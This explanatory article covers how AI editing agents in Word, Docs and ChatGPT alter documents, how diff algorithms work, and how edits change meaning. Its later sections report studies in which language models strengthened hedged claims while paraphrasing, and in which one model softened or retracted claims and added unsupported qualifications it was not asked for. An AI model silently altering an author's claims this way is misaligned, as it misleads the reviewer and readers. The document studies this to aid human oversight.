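# Making meaning changes visible when AI agents edit natural-language documents

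## How AI agents edit documents and what a diff shows the reviewer

A text-editing agent is an AI system that changes a document on a person's instruction, such as "shorten this report" or "make the introduction more formal". Microsoft Word, Google Docs and ChatGPT all include one. After an edit, the person decides whether to keep the result, usually by reading only the new text or by looking at a diff, a computed list of the differences between two texts. In a diff, most programs show deleted words struck through and added words coloured or underlined.

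A diff shows which characters changed, but not whether the meaning did. A meaning change is an edit that alters what the text commits its author to, and it can be as small as one word. For example, deleting "may" from a sentence about a drug turns a guess into a finding. An agent can also rewrite a whole paragraph for grammar without changing those commitments.

*Making Revisions Understandable* (Lan, Zhang and Dragut, 2026), a survey of research on text revision, defines an edit as a single coherent insertion, deletion or substitution. For example, inserting "in 1949" into "She died from an illness" is one edit. A revision is all the edits between one saved version and the next, so one revision can contain hundreds of edits.

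### Rewriting the text or replacing a passage

The simplest way for a language model to edit a document is regeneration, in which the model reads the old text and the instruction and writes the whole document again. Sentences that the person wanted left alone stay the same only if the model copies them exactly, and nothing in the procedure guarantees that it will.

The other way is replacement, in which the model specifies a passage and its new wording, and an ordinary program makes the swap. Anthropic's *Text editor tool* documents one such scheme for developers who build on the company's Claude models. Claude first asks to view the file, then sends a replacement command containing the old string and the new one. The developer's program searches the file for the old string, which must match exactly, including spaces and indentation. If there is exactly one match, the program makes the swap.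 If there is no match, it returns an error. If there is more than one, it returns an error with an instruction to include more surrounding text, so that only one place matches.

OpenAI's *Apply Patch* describes a closely related method in which the model writes a diff and the developer's program applies it to the file. The diff is therefore first an instruction to the program, and only afterwards a report of what changed. OpenAI advises developers to steer the model toward small, targeted edits and away from "huge rewrites".

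Unlike regeneration, replacement guarantees that everything outside the named passage stays exactly the same, because the model never has to reproduce it. The guarantee doesn't cover the passage itself, so an agent that names a whole page as the text to replace has in effect regenerated the page. Anthropic's tool also includes a command that creates a file with whatever content the model supplies, so an agent can still write out a full new version of a report.

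OpenAI says in *Introducing canvas* (2024) that it trained the model behind canvas, an editing panel for ChatGPT, to make targeted edits when the user had selected text and to favour rewrites otherwise. A user who typed "make this friendlier" without selecting anything was therefore likely to get a rewrite in which any sentence might have changed. In Microsoft's Copilot Pages, users draft a page alongside a chat. Microsoft warns that asking the chat to update the page might remove some content from earlier conversations, and advises users to check the page after edits.

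### What the reviewer sees in current products

Copilot in Word changes the document directly, according to Microsoft's *Edit with Copilot in Word*, a help page that was current in September 2026. The changes appear as tracked changes, which the user can accept or reject, only if Word's Track Changes feature is on. However, when Copilot edits a shared document and draws on Work IQ, the layer that connects it to a user's files, emails and meetings, it first shows a preview in the chat and waits for the user to confirm.

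Microsoft's statements conflict on whether Copilot can turn on Track Changes by itself. The help page lists this among the things Copilot cannot do. But Hendrich (2026) announced in an April company blog post, *Copilot in Word*, that users could now turn on Track Changes from Copilot and have changes marked "with word-level precision". In June, Microsoft (2026) told administrators that the feature would finish reaching Copilot users on Windows and Mac by early July, so the help page is probably out of date. Users can avoid the uncertainty by turning on Track Changes by hand before asking Copilot for anything.

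Google Docs has the opposite default. Gemini, Google's model, places its edits in the document as suggestions. According to Google's *Write & edit with Gemini in Docs* (2026), the user can accept these one at a time or all at once with a button, and only that user can see them until they are accepted. The user need not select any text first, so one instruction can produce suggestions throughout the document, which is when users are most tempted to accept them all at once.

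Anthropic makes a Word add-in for Claude. Anthropic's *Use Claude for Word* explains that when the user selects a passage, Claude edits only that passage. A tracked changes mode shows the original text as a deletion and the new text as an insertion.

Of the four, ChatGPT gives the reviewer the least help in seeing changes. OpenAI's help page *Working with writing blocks and code blocks in ChatGPT*, current in late November 2026, describes writing blocks as editable areas inside the chat where the user can ask for changes to a selection or the whole draft. It lists undo and redo buttons but no view of what changed. The older canvas panel had a "Show changes" button that displayed additions and deletions between versions, according to OpenAI's *What is the canvas feature in ChatGPT*. OpenAI removed canvas from its GPT-5.5 models in 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives GPT-5.5 Instant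 a readability upgrade*, and moved writing into the blocks. A user of the blocks who wants a diff probably has to copy both versions into another program.

Every diff also needs an older version to compare against, and which version is used starts to matter once an agent has edited a draft several times. Suppose the first round changes "may have reduced" to "seems to have reduced", and the third changes that to "reduced". A reviewer who compares each round with the previous one sees two small adjustments of tone in separate diffs. A comparison with the base version, the last one a person approved, shows "may have reduced" changed to "reduced", which makes the loss of doubt visible in a single diff.

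### How a program computes a diff

The method is about fifty years old. In 1976, Hunt and McIlroy's *An Algorithm for Differential File Comparison* presented the Unix program diff, which reports the differences between two files as a minimal list of line changes that would make either file match the other. They built it for vetting successive versions of "computer-maintained or computer-generated documents".

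A diff program works by finding the longest common subsequence of the old and new texts, which is the longest list of words that appear in both in the same order, though not necessarily next to each other. The program treats these words as unchanged. It marks all other words in the old text as deleted and all other words in the new text as inserted.

To find the subsequence, the program can work up from short beginnings of the two texts. Let L(i, j) be the length of the longest common subsequence of the first i words of the old text and the first j words of the new one. Then:

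- L(i, 0) = 0 and L(0, j) = 0, since an empty text has nothing in common with anything.
- If word i of the old text equals word j of the new text, L(i, j) = L(i−1, j−1) + 1.
- If they differ, L(i, j) is the larger of L(i−1, j) and L(i, j−1).

The second rule applies when the last words of the two versions are equal. It pairs them and adds one to the number of pairs found among the words before them. The third rule applies when the last words differ. At least one of them must then go unpaired, so the program tries leaving out each in turn and keeps the better result.

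In this example, the old text is "the drug may have reduced relapse" and the new text is "the drug reduced relapse". The table lists the old words down the side and the new words along the top.

| | (nothing) | the | drug | reduced | relapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| the | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| drug | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| may | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| have | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
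| reduced | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| relapse | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The bottom right cell shows that the two versions have four words in common. To find which four, the program works back from that cell. "Relapse" matches "relapse", so the program keeps the word and moves diagonally up and left. "Reduced" matches too. Next it compares "have" with "drug". They differ, and the cell above also holds 2, so the program moves up and marks "have" as deleted. It does the same with "may". Then "drug" and "the" match, and the process ends. The resulting diff is the deletion of "may have".

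The size of a diff depends on the same number. If the old text has m words, the new text has n, and they have L in common, the program marks m − L deletions and n − L insertions. In this example, that is 6 − 4 = 2 deletions and 4 − 4 = 0 insertions.

Filling in the whole table takes m × n steps, which is slow for long files, so practical programs take shortcuts. Hunt and McIlroy observed that on real data the time and space their program used grew roughly with the sum of the file lengths, even though the worst case grows with the product. Myers (1986) treated a diff as a path through the table from the top left corner to the bottom right. A step down deletes a word, a step to the right inserts one, and a diagonal step across a match changes nothing, so the smallest diff is the path with the fewest steps down and to the right. His algorithm takes time proportional to the length of the texts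 multiplied by the number of differences, so it compares nearly identical files quickly.

The diff program checks only whether two words are equal, not what they mean, so it treats a change to "may" the same as a change to "the".

### Why line diffs suit code and not prose

The items in the table can be lines instead of words, as they are in Unix diff and the many programming tools descended from it. Murata and Isahara showed in *Using the DIFF Command for Natural Language Processing* that putting each word on its own line before running diff turns a line diff into a word diff. The free program wdiff does this with two temporary files, as GNU's *Overview* explains.

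Lines work well for code because a programmer usually ends a line where an instruction ends. A changed line is then a changed instruction, and its neighbours stay where they were. In prose a line often ends where the margin happened to be. Here is a sentence that its author wrapped at 40 characters, before and after an agent replaced "In" with "During":

```
- In a trial of 84 adults, the drug may
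- have reduced relapse, although follow-up
- lasted only six weeks.
+ During a trial of 84 adults, the drug
+ may have reduced relapse, although
+ follow-up lasted only six weeks.
```

The extra letters push "may" onto the second line, which pushes "follow-up" onto the third, so the line diff marks all three lines as changed. A word diff shows one word deleted and one inserted. GNU's *The word difference finder* recommends word comparison for this case, where a few words have changed and paragraphs have been "refilled". Many writing programs instead store each paragraph as a single long line, so a line diff marks the entire paragraph as changed when one comma is added.

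Word diffs solve the wrapping problem but not others, such as showing that text has moved. A common subsequence has to keep its order, so the program can only report a moved passage as a deletion in one place and an insertion in another. Suppose an agent swaps two neighbouring paragraphs of 40 and 60 words. Apart from chance matches between them, the diff will keep the longer one as unchanged and mark the shorter as deleted and inserted, showing 80 changed words even though the agent altered no sentence. The deletion and the insertion may also be pages apart. If "follow-up lasted only six weeks" moves to the end of the paper and becomes "follow-up lasted six weeks", the diff shows five words deleted and four inserted, but doesn't single out the missing "only". The reviewer has to notice that the two passages belong together and compare them by eye.

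Rewording causes a different problem, because words that happen to match split a single edit into pieces. For example, an agent might change "the effect of the drug was small" to "the drug had little effect". The longest common subsequence is two words long and could be either "the drug" or "the effect". One diff program may keep "the drug" and mark changes on either side of it. Another may keep "the" and "effect" and mark "drug had little" as new. Both diffs are minimal, with five words deleted and three inserted, but neither shows that the agent rephrased a clause.

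A diff can also show two edits as one change. If an agent turns "may have lowered relapse" into "reduced relapse", a word diff shows a single replacement of three words with one. Changing "lowered" to "reduced" is a matter of taste, but deleting "may have" makes the claim more certain. A reviewer who notices only the first edit and accepts the replacement also approves the second.

Lan and colleagues make the same complaint about string-matching methods in general, saying that they compare only the wording, often group together edits that differ in meaning, and can miss paraphrase and moved text. Newer methods match passages by meaning instead. *Ragged Blocks* (Cohen and Chugh, 2025), which looks at how editors draw text, points out that the display also has limits. Colours and underlines sit within or between lines, so they can mark words and lines but show little about larger structure,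 such as whether two distant marks are halves of one edit.

### The drug trial and the three clinics

A medical report might contain the sentence "In a trial of 84 adults, the drug may have reduced relapse, although follow-up lasted only six weeks." A person asks an agent to tighten it, and the agent returns "In a six-week trial of 84 adults, the drug reduced relapse."

The new sentence reads better and its numbers are all correct, but it makes a stronger claim. The edit removed the hedge "may have" and the caveat about follow-up. The adjective "six-week" still gives the duration, but without "although" and "only", the sentence no longer presents it as a reason for caution about the result.

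A second edit to the same imaginary report changes "Participants were recruited from three clinics" to "Three clinics recruited the participants". A methods specialist might want to know whether the clinics or the researchers did the recruiting, but for nearly everyone else the two sentences make the same claim.

The counts below come from a word diff that ignores capitals and punctuation. In the drug sentence, the diff keeps ten words, deletes "may", "have", "although", "follow-up", "lasted", "only", "six" and "weeks", and inserts "six-week". In the clinic sentence, it keeps only "three clinics" and marks every other word as changed, including "recruited" and "participants", which appear in both versions but in a different order.

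| Edit | Words deleted | Words inserted | Total changed | Share of all words, old and new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug sentence, whole | 8 | 1 | 9 | 31% |
| Drug sentence, hedge only | 2 | 0 | 2 | 7% |
| Drug sentence, caveat only | 6 | 1 | 7 | 24% |
| Clinic sentence | 4 | 3 | 7 | 64% |

Relative to length, the harmless clinic edit has twice the diff of the harmful drug edit. The drug edit changes more words, nine to seven, but it combines two changes in meaning. Counted separately, the lost caveat is seven words, the same as the clinic edit, and the lost hedge is the smallest edit in the table. A tool that hid edits of fewer than three words to reduce clutter would hide the loss of the hedge, and one that flagged edits of seven words or more would flag the clinic edit along with the lost caveat.

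Other ways of counting do not help. Wdiff treats anything between two spaces as a word, including punctuation, which gives totals of eleven for the drug sentence and nine for the one about clinics. A line diff with each sentence on its own line shows both edits as one line removed and one line added. If an agent replaces the whole drug sentence and the program tracks it as a single replacement, the reviewer sees 18 words struck through followed by 11 new ones, and has to read both sentences in full to notice that "may have" is missing.

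The caveat also shows how a diff can scatter one edit across a sentence. The program marks the added "six-week" near the start, then the deleted hedge, and the deleted clause at the end. A reviewer reading left to right first sees an added fact, which looks like a gain in precision, and has no particular reason to connect it with the clause deleted later.

### Edit size and meaning in revised papers

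Two invented sentences show only that the size of an edit need not match how much it changes the meaning. *Re3* (Ruan, Kuznetsov and Gurevych, 2024) studied real edits by comparing 314 scientific papers with their revised versions after peer review. The papers came from fields including language technology, public health and computational biology. For each sample, three trained annotators from a team of six master's students labelled every edited sentence with what the author did (added, deleted, modified and so on) and why. The reasons ranged from grammar and clarity to changes in facts, evidence or claims. The dataset contains 11,648 sentence edits, and the annotators' agreement on labels was substantial, at 0.78 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

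The researchers used these labels to compute two ratios for each paper. The edit ratio, which is the number of sentence edits divided by the number of sentences in the original, averaged 18.45%. The semantic edit ratio, which counts only the edits that annotators labelled as changing facts, evidence or claims, averaged 11.18%. So in a typical paper, somewhat more than a third of the edits did not change the substance.

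Papers with a high edit ratio often did not have a high semantic edit ratio, and Ruan and colleagues suggest that the heavily revised papers typically had language problems. A reviewer who judged those revisions by how much text the diff highlighted would have spent the most time on grammar.

The study examined edits by people answering peer reviewers, so its proportions don't measure how agents edit. Its ratios also count sentences, whereas a word diff counts words, and its semantic label covers welcome additions such as new evidence as well as changes that a reviewer would want to stop. The weak link between how much of a document changed and how much of its substance changed still carries over to agents' edits.

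The type of edit was a better clue to its purpose than the amount of editing. Authors typically added or deleted whole sentences to change a fact or a claim, never just to polish the prose, and they usually fixed grammar and clarity by modifying existing sentences. If agents behave at all similarly, every added or deleted sentence is worth checking. Modified sentences, such as the drug sentence, are harder to review because the edit may be polish or a change in substance.

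## The kinds of meaning change an edit can make

In 1981 Lester Faigley and Stephen Witte published a scheme that sorts edits by their effect on meaning, to compare how skilled and unskilled writers revise. Many later schemes descend from it, and Guislain's *Revision* (1988) reproduces it in a review of the research of that period. The scheme separates surface changes, which neither add nor remove information, from text-base changes, which add or delete content. Surface changes are either formal, such as spelling and punctuation, or paraphrases. A text-base change is a macrostructure change if it would alter a summary of the text, and a microstructure change otherwise.

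The summary test is a practical way to rank changes by importance. If an agent changed the number of clinics in the drug report from three to four, few summaries would differ. If it changed "reduced relapse" to "did not reduce relapse", all of them would. The result can depend on the summary's length, however. A one-page summary would probably mention the six-week follow-up and a one-line summary probably wouldn't, so deleting that caveat would count as a major change only if the test used the longer summary.

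Hedges fit the scheme badly. Faigley and Witte listed "Tense, Number, Modality" among the formal changes, next to spelling. Modality is the possibility or obligation that words such as "may" and "must" express. Read literally, the scheme puts deleting "may" in the same class as correcting a comma. The deletion could also count as a text-base change because it removes information, and the categories alone don't settle which reading is right. This ambiguity probably mattered little to Faigley and Witte, who were comparing the habits of 18 writers, but it matters a lot to someone approving a medical report.

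### From student essays to edit intentions

Zhang and Litman (2015), in *Annotation and Classification of Argumentative Writing Revisions*, kept the split between surface and text-based changes and subdivided both by the part of an argument that changed. Their scheme has three surface purposes (organization, word usage, and conventions such as spelling) and five text-based ones (claims, reasoning, evidence, rebuttals and general content). They applied it to essays by 85 high school students, pairing each sentence in the first draft with its counterpart in the second and labelling every pair that differed.

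With these labels, a reviewer could read the edits to claims first and leave word usage for later. However, the labels don't show whether an edit makes a claim stronger or weaker. Changing "the drug may work" to "the drug works" counts as an edit to a claim, and so does the reverse. Reordering counts as a surface change, even when it alters the emphasis. Caveats fit best under "rebuttal/reservation", but that category appeared only once in 1,757 sentence revisions, so the study provides almost no evidence about them.

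Other researchers kept inventing schemes for their own material. In *UNIT*, Lan, Aljebreen and Dragut (2025) found 24 such schemes, with 232 categories in total. Only 58.6% of the categories had both a definition and at least one example. Some were very broad. "Copy-editing" in one Wikipedia scheme, for example, overlapped with other schemes' categories for grammar, punctuation, rephrasing and change of point of view, so it could cover both a corrected comma and a removed opinion.

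The 2026 survey by Lan and colleagues organises this research around edit intentions, meaning the editor's goal in making each edit. In a simplified scheme that they present as typical, fluency and formatting are surface edits, while elaboration, verification and simplification change the meaning. This is a problem for oversight because an edit's goal can differ from its effect. If a person asks an agent to tighten a sentence and the agent deletes "may have", the natural label is simplification. The label is accurate, but a reviewer can't tell from it that the claim became stronger.

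The survey's formal definition also gives each edit a single intention, and Lan and colleagues list edits with several intentions as an open problem. The problem is worse when a label covers a whole sentence, because a sentence can contain more than one edit. Ruan and colleagues broke 1,453 modified sentences from scientific papers into 2,676 smaller edits, nearly two per sentence.

### Eight kinds of change that matter for oversight

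A person approving an agent's work needs to know which commitment changed and in which direction. The table sorts edits by these two things, using invented sentences. The counts come from a word diff that ignores capitals and punctuation. The last column applies if the old sentence was true or, for the rule about clinics, in force.

| Kind of change | Before | After | Words deleted / inserted | Status of the new sentence |
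|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty raised | The results suggest that the drug works. | The results show that the drug works. | 1 / 1 | Goes beyond the evidence |
| Caveat dropped | Relapse fell, although follow-up lasted only six weeks. | Relapse fell. | 6 / 0 | True |
| Scope widened | Patients tolerated the drug well. | Patients tolerate the drug well. | 1 / 1 | Goes beyond the evidence |
| Quantity altered | Relapse fell from 30% to 21%, or 9 percentage points. | Relapse fell from 30% to 21%, or 9 percent. | 2 / 1 | False |
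| Obligation weakened | Clinics shall report side effects within a day. | Clinics should report side effects within a day. | 1 / 1 | A different rule |
| Correlation made causal | Longer sleep correlated with fewer relapses. | Longer sleep led to fewer relapses. | 2 / 2 | Goes beyond the evidence |
| Emphasis reversed | Although the drug reduced relapse, it caused nausea. | Although the drug caused nausea, it reduced relapse. | 3 / 3 | True |
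| Stance neutralised | Withholding the nausea data was wrong. | Withholding the nausea data was controversial. | 1 / 1 | Possibly true, but no longer a judgement |

All eight changes appear in the diff, but four of them replace just one word with another, as a typo correction does. Changing "tolerated" to "tolerate" turns a report about the patients in one trial into a claim about patients in general, yet it is especially easy to mistake for a grammar correction.

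Only the edit to the quantity makes the document plainly false. A fall from 30% to 21% is 9 percentage points, or 30 percent of the original rate. An agent could easily make this edit while cutting words. The edits to certainty, scope and cause are harder to refute, because the new sentences might be true. Longer sleep may prevent relapse even though the study hasn't shown it, so a fact-checker who looks for evidence against the sentence may find none and let it through.

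When an agent drops a caveat, the longer sentence entails the shorter one, meaning that if the longer one is true, the shorter one must be true as well. A reviewer who checks only whether the new sentence is still correct will therefore approve the deletion. It is more useful to check whether the new text also entails the old one. For example, someone who read only "Relapse fell" would not know that follow-up lasted six weeks.

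Even that question doesn't reveal the reversed emphasis, since both versions state the same two facts. Readers tend to take the main clause as the point, so they read the first version as a warning and the second as a recommendation. The diff doesn't help much either, because the swap looks like a harmless move.

The last two kinds of change can't be judged by whether the new wording is true. A rule can be in force, but it can't be true or false. In contracts and technical standards, "shall" usually states a requirement and "should" a recommendation, so a clinic that reports a side effect after a week breaks the "shall" rule but only disregards the "should" version. Changing "wrong" to "controversial" replaces the author's own judgement with a remark that people disagree, and no evidence can show which of the two the author wants to say.

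Negation can be grouped with quantity because adding or removing a small word can reverse a result. Moving the word can also change a claim. An edit might turn "The trial did not find that the drug was harmful" into "The trial found that the drug was not harmful". Both sentences contain "not", but the first could describe a trial too small to detect any harm, while the second reports evidence of safety.

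Edits that make a claim more cautious also need checking. If "this drug damages the liver" becomes "this drug may damage the liver", the new sentence is still true but warns patients less. Narrowing a warning from all patients to elderly ones has a similar effect.

An edit can also change the meaning of a claim far from the edited text. Suppose a report defines relapse as "any return of symptoms" and an agent changes the definition to "a return to hospital". The sentence "nine patients relapsed" in the results section is unmarked but now probably wrong. A reviewer who looks only at marked sentences would see the changed definition but might not think of the results that depend on it.

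### How well people agree on the labels

Raw percentages make agreement look better than it is, because most edits to existing sentences are surface edits and two people who guess "surface" every time will always agree. Researchers therefore subtract the agreement that chance would produce. For two annotators the usual measure is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

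Suppose two people label the same 100 modified sentences. Each calls 85 of them surface edits and 15 meaning changes, and they agree on 90. Chance agreement is 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.61. Although that kappa sounds respectable, they agree on only 10 of the 20 sentences that at least one of them marked as changing the meaning.

Zhang and Litman reported kappas between 0.74 and 1 for their eight purposes, but some of the perfect scores mean little. The kappa for rebuttals was 1 in both sets of essays, although the final labels contain only one rebuttal edit in the first set and none in the second.

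Ruan and colleagues' results are more informative because they reported agreement before and after working through their annotators' disagreements. They used Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure that works for three or more people. On five practice papers, agreement was 0.99 for matching old sentences to new ones, but only 0.40 for the labels. The team then discussed disagreements and common mistakes and had the annotators label the practice papers again. Agreement reached 0.75 on the first batch of real papers and 0.78 by the end.

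Part of that improvement must come from learning the scheme's rules, such as where a claim ends and a fact begins. So 0.78 shows that trained people can apply the same conventions, but not that ordinary reviewers would agree about what an edit did to the meaning. For people without the training, 0.40 is probably the better guide. The conventions also leave doubt about how to label edits to hedges. Ruan and colleagues' definition of a grammar edit includes corrections of tense and modality, as Faigley and Witte's formal changes did. But one of Ruan and colleagues' examples of a changed claim is an added clause saying that more research seems necessary, so deleting "may" could plausibly be labelled either a grammar edit or a changed claim.

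Whether an edit appears to change meaning can also depend on how much context the annotator sees. If authors rename their method throughout a paper, an annotator who sees only one pair of sentences may think they switched to a different method. An annotator who sees both full versions can tell that only the name changed, which Ruan and colleagues count as an edit for clarity. In *A Dataset for Document-Level Simplification of Wikipedia Pages* (2023), Laban and colleagues worked with active editors of Simple English Wikipedia to label about 40,000 edits and found that at least 43% required context from the wider document.

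### How accurately software assigns intentions

Researchers usually score classifiers with an F-score, which combines precision (P, the share of flagged cases that are real) with the detection rate, or recall (R, the share of real cases found). The F-score is 2PR / (P + R), and it is high only when both are high. Zhang and Litman trained a classifier to separate surface from text-based edits in modified sentences. It scored about 55 out of 100 on both sets of essays, compared with 37 and 34 for always choosing the more common answer. Laban and colleagues' best model scored 70.6 on the finer categories of their Wikipedia edits. The two results are for different tasks, so the gap between them doesn't measure progress.

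Ruan and colleagues tested Llama 2, a language model that Meta released in 2023, by showing it labelled examples and asking for the intention of new edits. Its accuracy was 0.70 over 8,937 edits. It did better on sentences that authors had added or deleted whole (0.78) than on modified sentences (0.65). The results by label for modified sentences are much less even:

| Label | Modified sentences | Detection rate | Precision |
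|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 1,309 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Clarity | 1,838 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| Fact or evidence | 1,530 | 0.48 | 0.82 |
| Claim | 297 | 0.01 | 0.14 |

The model found about three of the 297 changed claims. It labelled too many edits as improvements in clarity, and about half of those labels were wrong. Missing nearly all the changed claims barely affected its overall accuracy because they made up only 6% of the modified sentences. The model detected 73% of claims in added and deleted sentences, so it could often recognise a claim, but it rarely noticed when changing a few words in an existing sentence altered one.

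Models from late 2026 are far more capable than Llama 2 and probably do much better on this test. But Llama 2's decent average hid its failure to detect changed claims, which is still a good reason to ask any vendor for that detection rate separately from overall accuracy.

### Edits with no settled answer

Clearer definitions help with some disagreements. The combined scheme in *UNIT*, which came with improved definitions and examples, produced higher agreement than the existing schemes it was compared with. More context helps with other disagreements, but some will remain even with both, because readers differ about what the words commit an author to. If an agent changes "the results suggest" to "the results indicate", some scientists will see a stronger claim and others will see a synonym. Similarly, only a specialist might see a change in the clinic sentence from the drug report.

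Edits like these have no right answer for a better tool to find. Flagging "indicate" is a false alarm by one annotator's labels and a correct detection by another's, so a tool's measured detection rate depends partly on whom the testers asked. Zhang and Litman settled disagreements by choosing one annotator's labels after discussion. Ruan and colleagues took a majority vote of three, which turns a two-to-one split into a single answer, but they also published all three sets of labels, so testers can score a tool separately on the edits where everyone agreed. In everyday review, it is sensible to show the author both wordings of a disputed edit and ask which one they mean.

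## How often AI editors change meaning

How often AI editors change meaning depends on what the person asks for, which model does the editing and what the researchers count as a change. Four research groups published measurements in 2026, each covering a different part of the problem. None counted all eight kinds of change described above in a sample of everyday requests to a product such as Copilot or Gemini, so their percentages may not apply to ordinary use.

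### How often a paraphrase changes certainty

Deleting "may have" from the drug sentence is an example of certainty distortion, in which a rewrite that should keep a claim's meaning changes how confident the claim sounds. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how often language models do this. They had five models rewrite 397 single-sentence findings from scientific papers and 800 sentences from radiology reports. They chose half of the radiology sentences because they contained a phrase such as "suggests" or "compatible with". The instructions were short, like those an ordinary user might type: paraphrase the sentence, rewrite the finding as The New York Times would report it, or put the radiology sentence into simple language for a patient.

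An LLM judge, meaning a language model prompted to compare or grade texts, then saw each original next to its rewrite without knowing which was which. It picked the more certain text or reported no clear difference. If c stands for the certainty of a text, the difference for one pair is

δ = c(rewrite) − c(original)

The distortion rate is the share of pairs in which δ is not zero. It is the sum of the share in which certainty rose and the share in which it fell.

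| Model | Finding, paraphrased | Finding, as news | Radiology, paraphrased | Radiology, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% |

The first column matters most for editing. Between 37.5% and 64% of the paraphrased findings expressed a different level of certainty from the original, even though a request to paraphrase is not a request to strengthen or weaken a claim.

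The news rewrites were worse, partly because some models imitated science journalism and wrote that researchers "discovered" something. Imitation probably doesn't explain all of it, because the same judge found a change in only 23.9% of pairs when it compared the findings with human-written news sentences about them. Belem and colleagues warn that this isn't a controlled comparison, since journalists had different aims and more context than the models.

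These rates include changes the judge rated as either "slightly" or "clearly" present, in either direction. People also disagree a lot about certainty. When 129 participants compared 240 of the pairs, Krippendorff's alpha was only about 0.25, compared with 0.78 for Ruan and colleagues' trained annotators on edit labels. The judge matched the average opinion better than a typical participant did, so it's a reasonable stand-in for an average reader. But an author reviewing the paraphrased findings would probably accept many of the slight changes, and the share the author would reject could be well below 37.5%.

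The rates were lower in whole documents. The models paraphrased, simplified or summarised 500 academic abstracts and 800 radiology reports, and the judge compared each claim with its counterpart in the new text. Certainty changed for 15% to 25% of the claims in abstracts and for 2% to 5% of the sentences in radiology reports. Belem and colleagues treat these figures as preliminary because they had not checked how claims were matched against human readers' matches. The figures probably also miss some dropped caveats, because a claim that disappeared from the new text had no counterpart to compare.

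### Which way the certainty moves

Most of the models raised certainty more often than they lowered it. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Qwen3 8B raised it 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, on both scientific findings and radiology sentences. GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 70B raised and lowered certainty about equally often on scientific findings. On radiology sentences, GPT-5.4 nano raised it three times as often as it lowered it, while Llama lowered it more often than it raised it.

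A heavily hedged sentence can hardly become less certain, which could skew results towards increases in certainty. To check for this, Belem and colleagues compared equally large groups of low-certainty and high-certainty sources. On scientific findings, every model except GPT-5.4 nano raised the certainty of 50% to 75% of the hedged sentences but lowered the certainty of only 20% to 50% of the confident ones. Claude Haiku and Gemini also strengthened about a fifth of the findings that were already confident.

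To test whether larger models avoid the problem, the researchers repeated the news task and the radiology paraphrase with larger models from three of the families. The table gives the share of rewrites in which certainty rose and the share in which it fell. The share that fell is the total distortion rate minus the share that rose.

| Model | News: rose | News: fell | Radiology: rose | Radiology: fell |
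|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 23.2% | 21.1% | 20.8% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 31.0% | 16.2% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.6% | 25.2% | 19.9% | 9.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7% | 24.0% | 17.4% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 48.6% | 26.7% | 14.8% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9% | 19.6% | 15.5% | 3.1% |

Claude Opus 4.7, a larger model than Claude Haiku, distorted far fewer news rewrites but about as many radiology paraphrases. GPT-5.4 differed from the other models. When it rewrote findings as news, it made them less certain twice as often as more certain, and it did the reverse on radiology sentences. Reviewers therefore can't assume that every model overstates every claim.

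Random word choice doesn't fully explain the distortion either. When the researchers turned off the randomness in how models pick words, distortion went up, mostly because the models more often made claims sound more certain. The researchers also tested whether models strengthen the claims they already agree with, and found no meaningful correlation. The models may instead have learned the habits of particular genres, or the training that makes them helpful may favour text that sounds decisive.

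Instructing the model to preserve meaning helps a little. The researchers added three instructions to the scientific tasks: keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported, and don't change the certainty. Averaged over the five original models, distortion fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news. The instruction about certainty mainly corrected the tendency to make claims more certain. In paraphrases, such increases fell from 26.7% to 19.4%, which left them about as common as decreases. A user who adds all three instructions should therefore expect fewer inflated claims, but about two paraphrases in five will still differ from the original in certainty.

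If people use such models widely, hedges should become rarer in published writing, and they have in machine-learning abstracts. *SciZoom* (Jang, Lee and Choi, 2026) collects 44,946 papers from four conferences between 2020 and 2025 and splits them at the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Ten hedging words, including "may", "suggest" and "likely", fell from a combined 1.88 per 1,000 words before the release to 1.45 after it, a drop of 22.8%. Abstracts averaged 177 words, so hedges went from about one in every three abstracts to one in every four. Assertive words such as "demonstrate" and "prove" barely changed in frequency.

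Jang and colleagues read this pattern as a sign of AI editing, arguing that a change in research norms would also have made assertive words more common. That argument is weak, because researchers could start using "may" less often without using "prove" more often. The topics of machine-learning papers also changed a great deal in those years, and Jang and colleagues didn't identify which abstracts AI had edited. Their result fits the experiments, but on its own it is poor evidence that models removed the hedges.

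### Requests that make a model retreat

A different request can shift the meaning in the opposite direction. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, took 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers that predate ChatGPT. They gave each paragraph to 12 models, with one sentence on where in the paper it appeared, and asked for a revision that "holds up under peer review". The originals contained 482 claims, and another language model labelled what happened to each claim in each rewrite. A claim was softened if the rewrite made it more tentative or limited it to the tested settings. It was retracted if, according to the rewrite, the claim as originally stated does not hold or has not been shown.

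OpenAI's GPT-6-astra softened 38% of the claims and retracted 7.9%. The older GPT-4o softened 15% and retracted 0.2%. Claude Opus 5.5 softened 12% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro softened 8%. Only GPT-6-astra retracted more than 1%. It retracted claims especially often in paragraphs that analysed results, with at least one retraction in about 40% of them.

GPT-6-astra also added qualifications that had no basis in the paragraph it received, such as a statement that the results "do not by themselves establish" a conclusion. Liao and colleagues counted 0.94 of these per 100 words in the model's output and 0.04 in the authors' originals.

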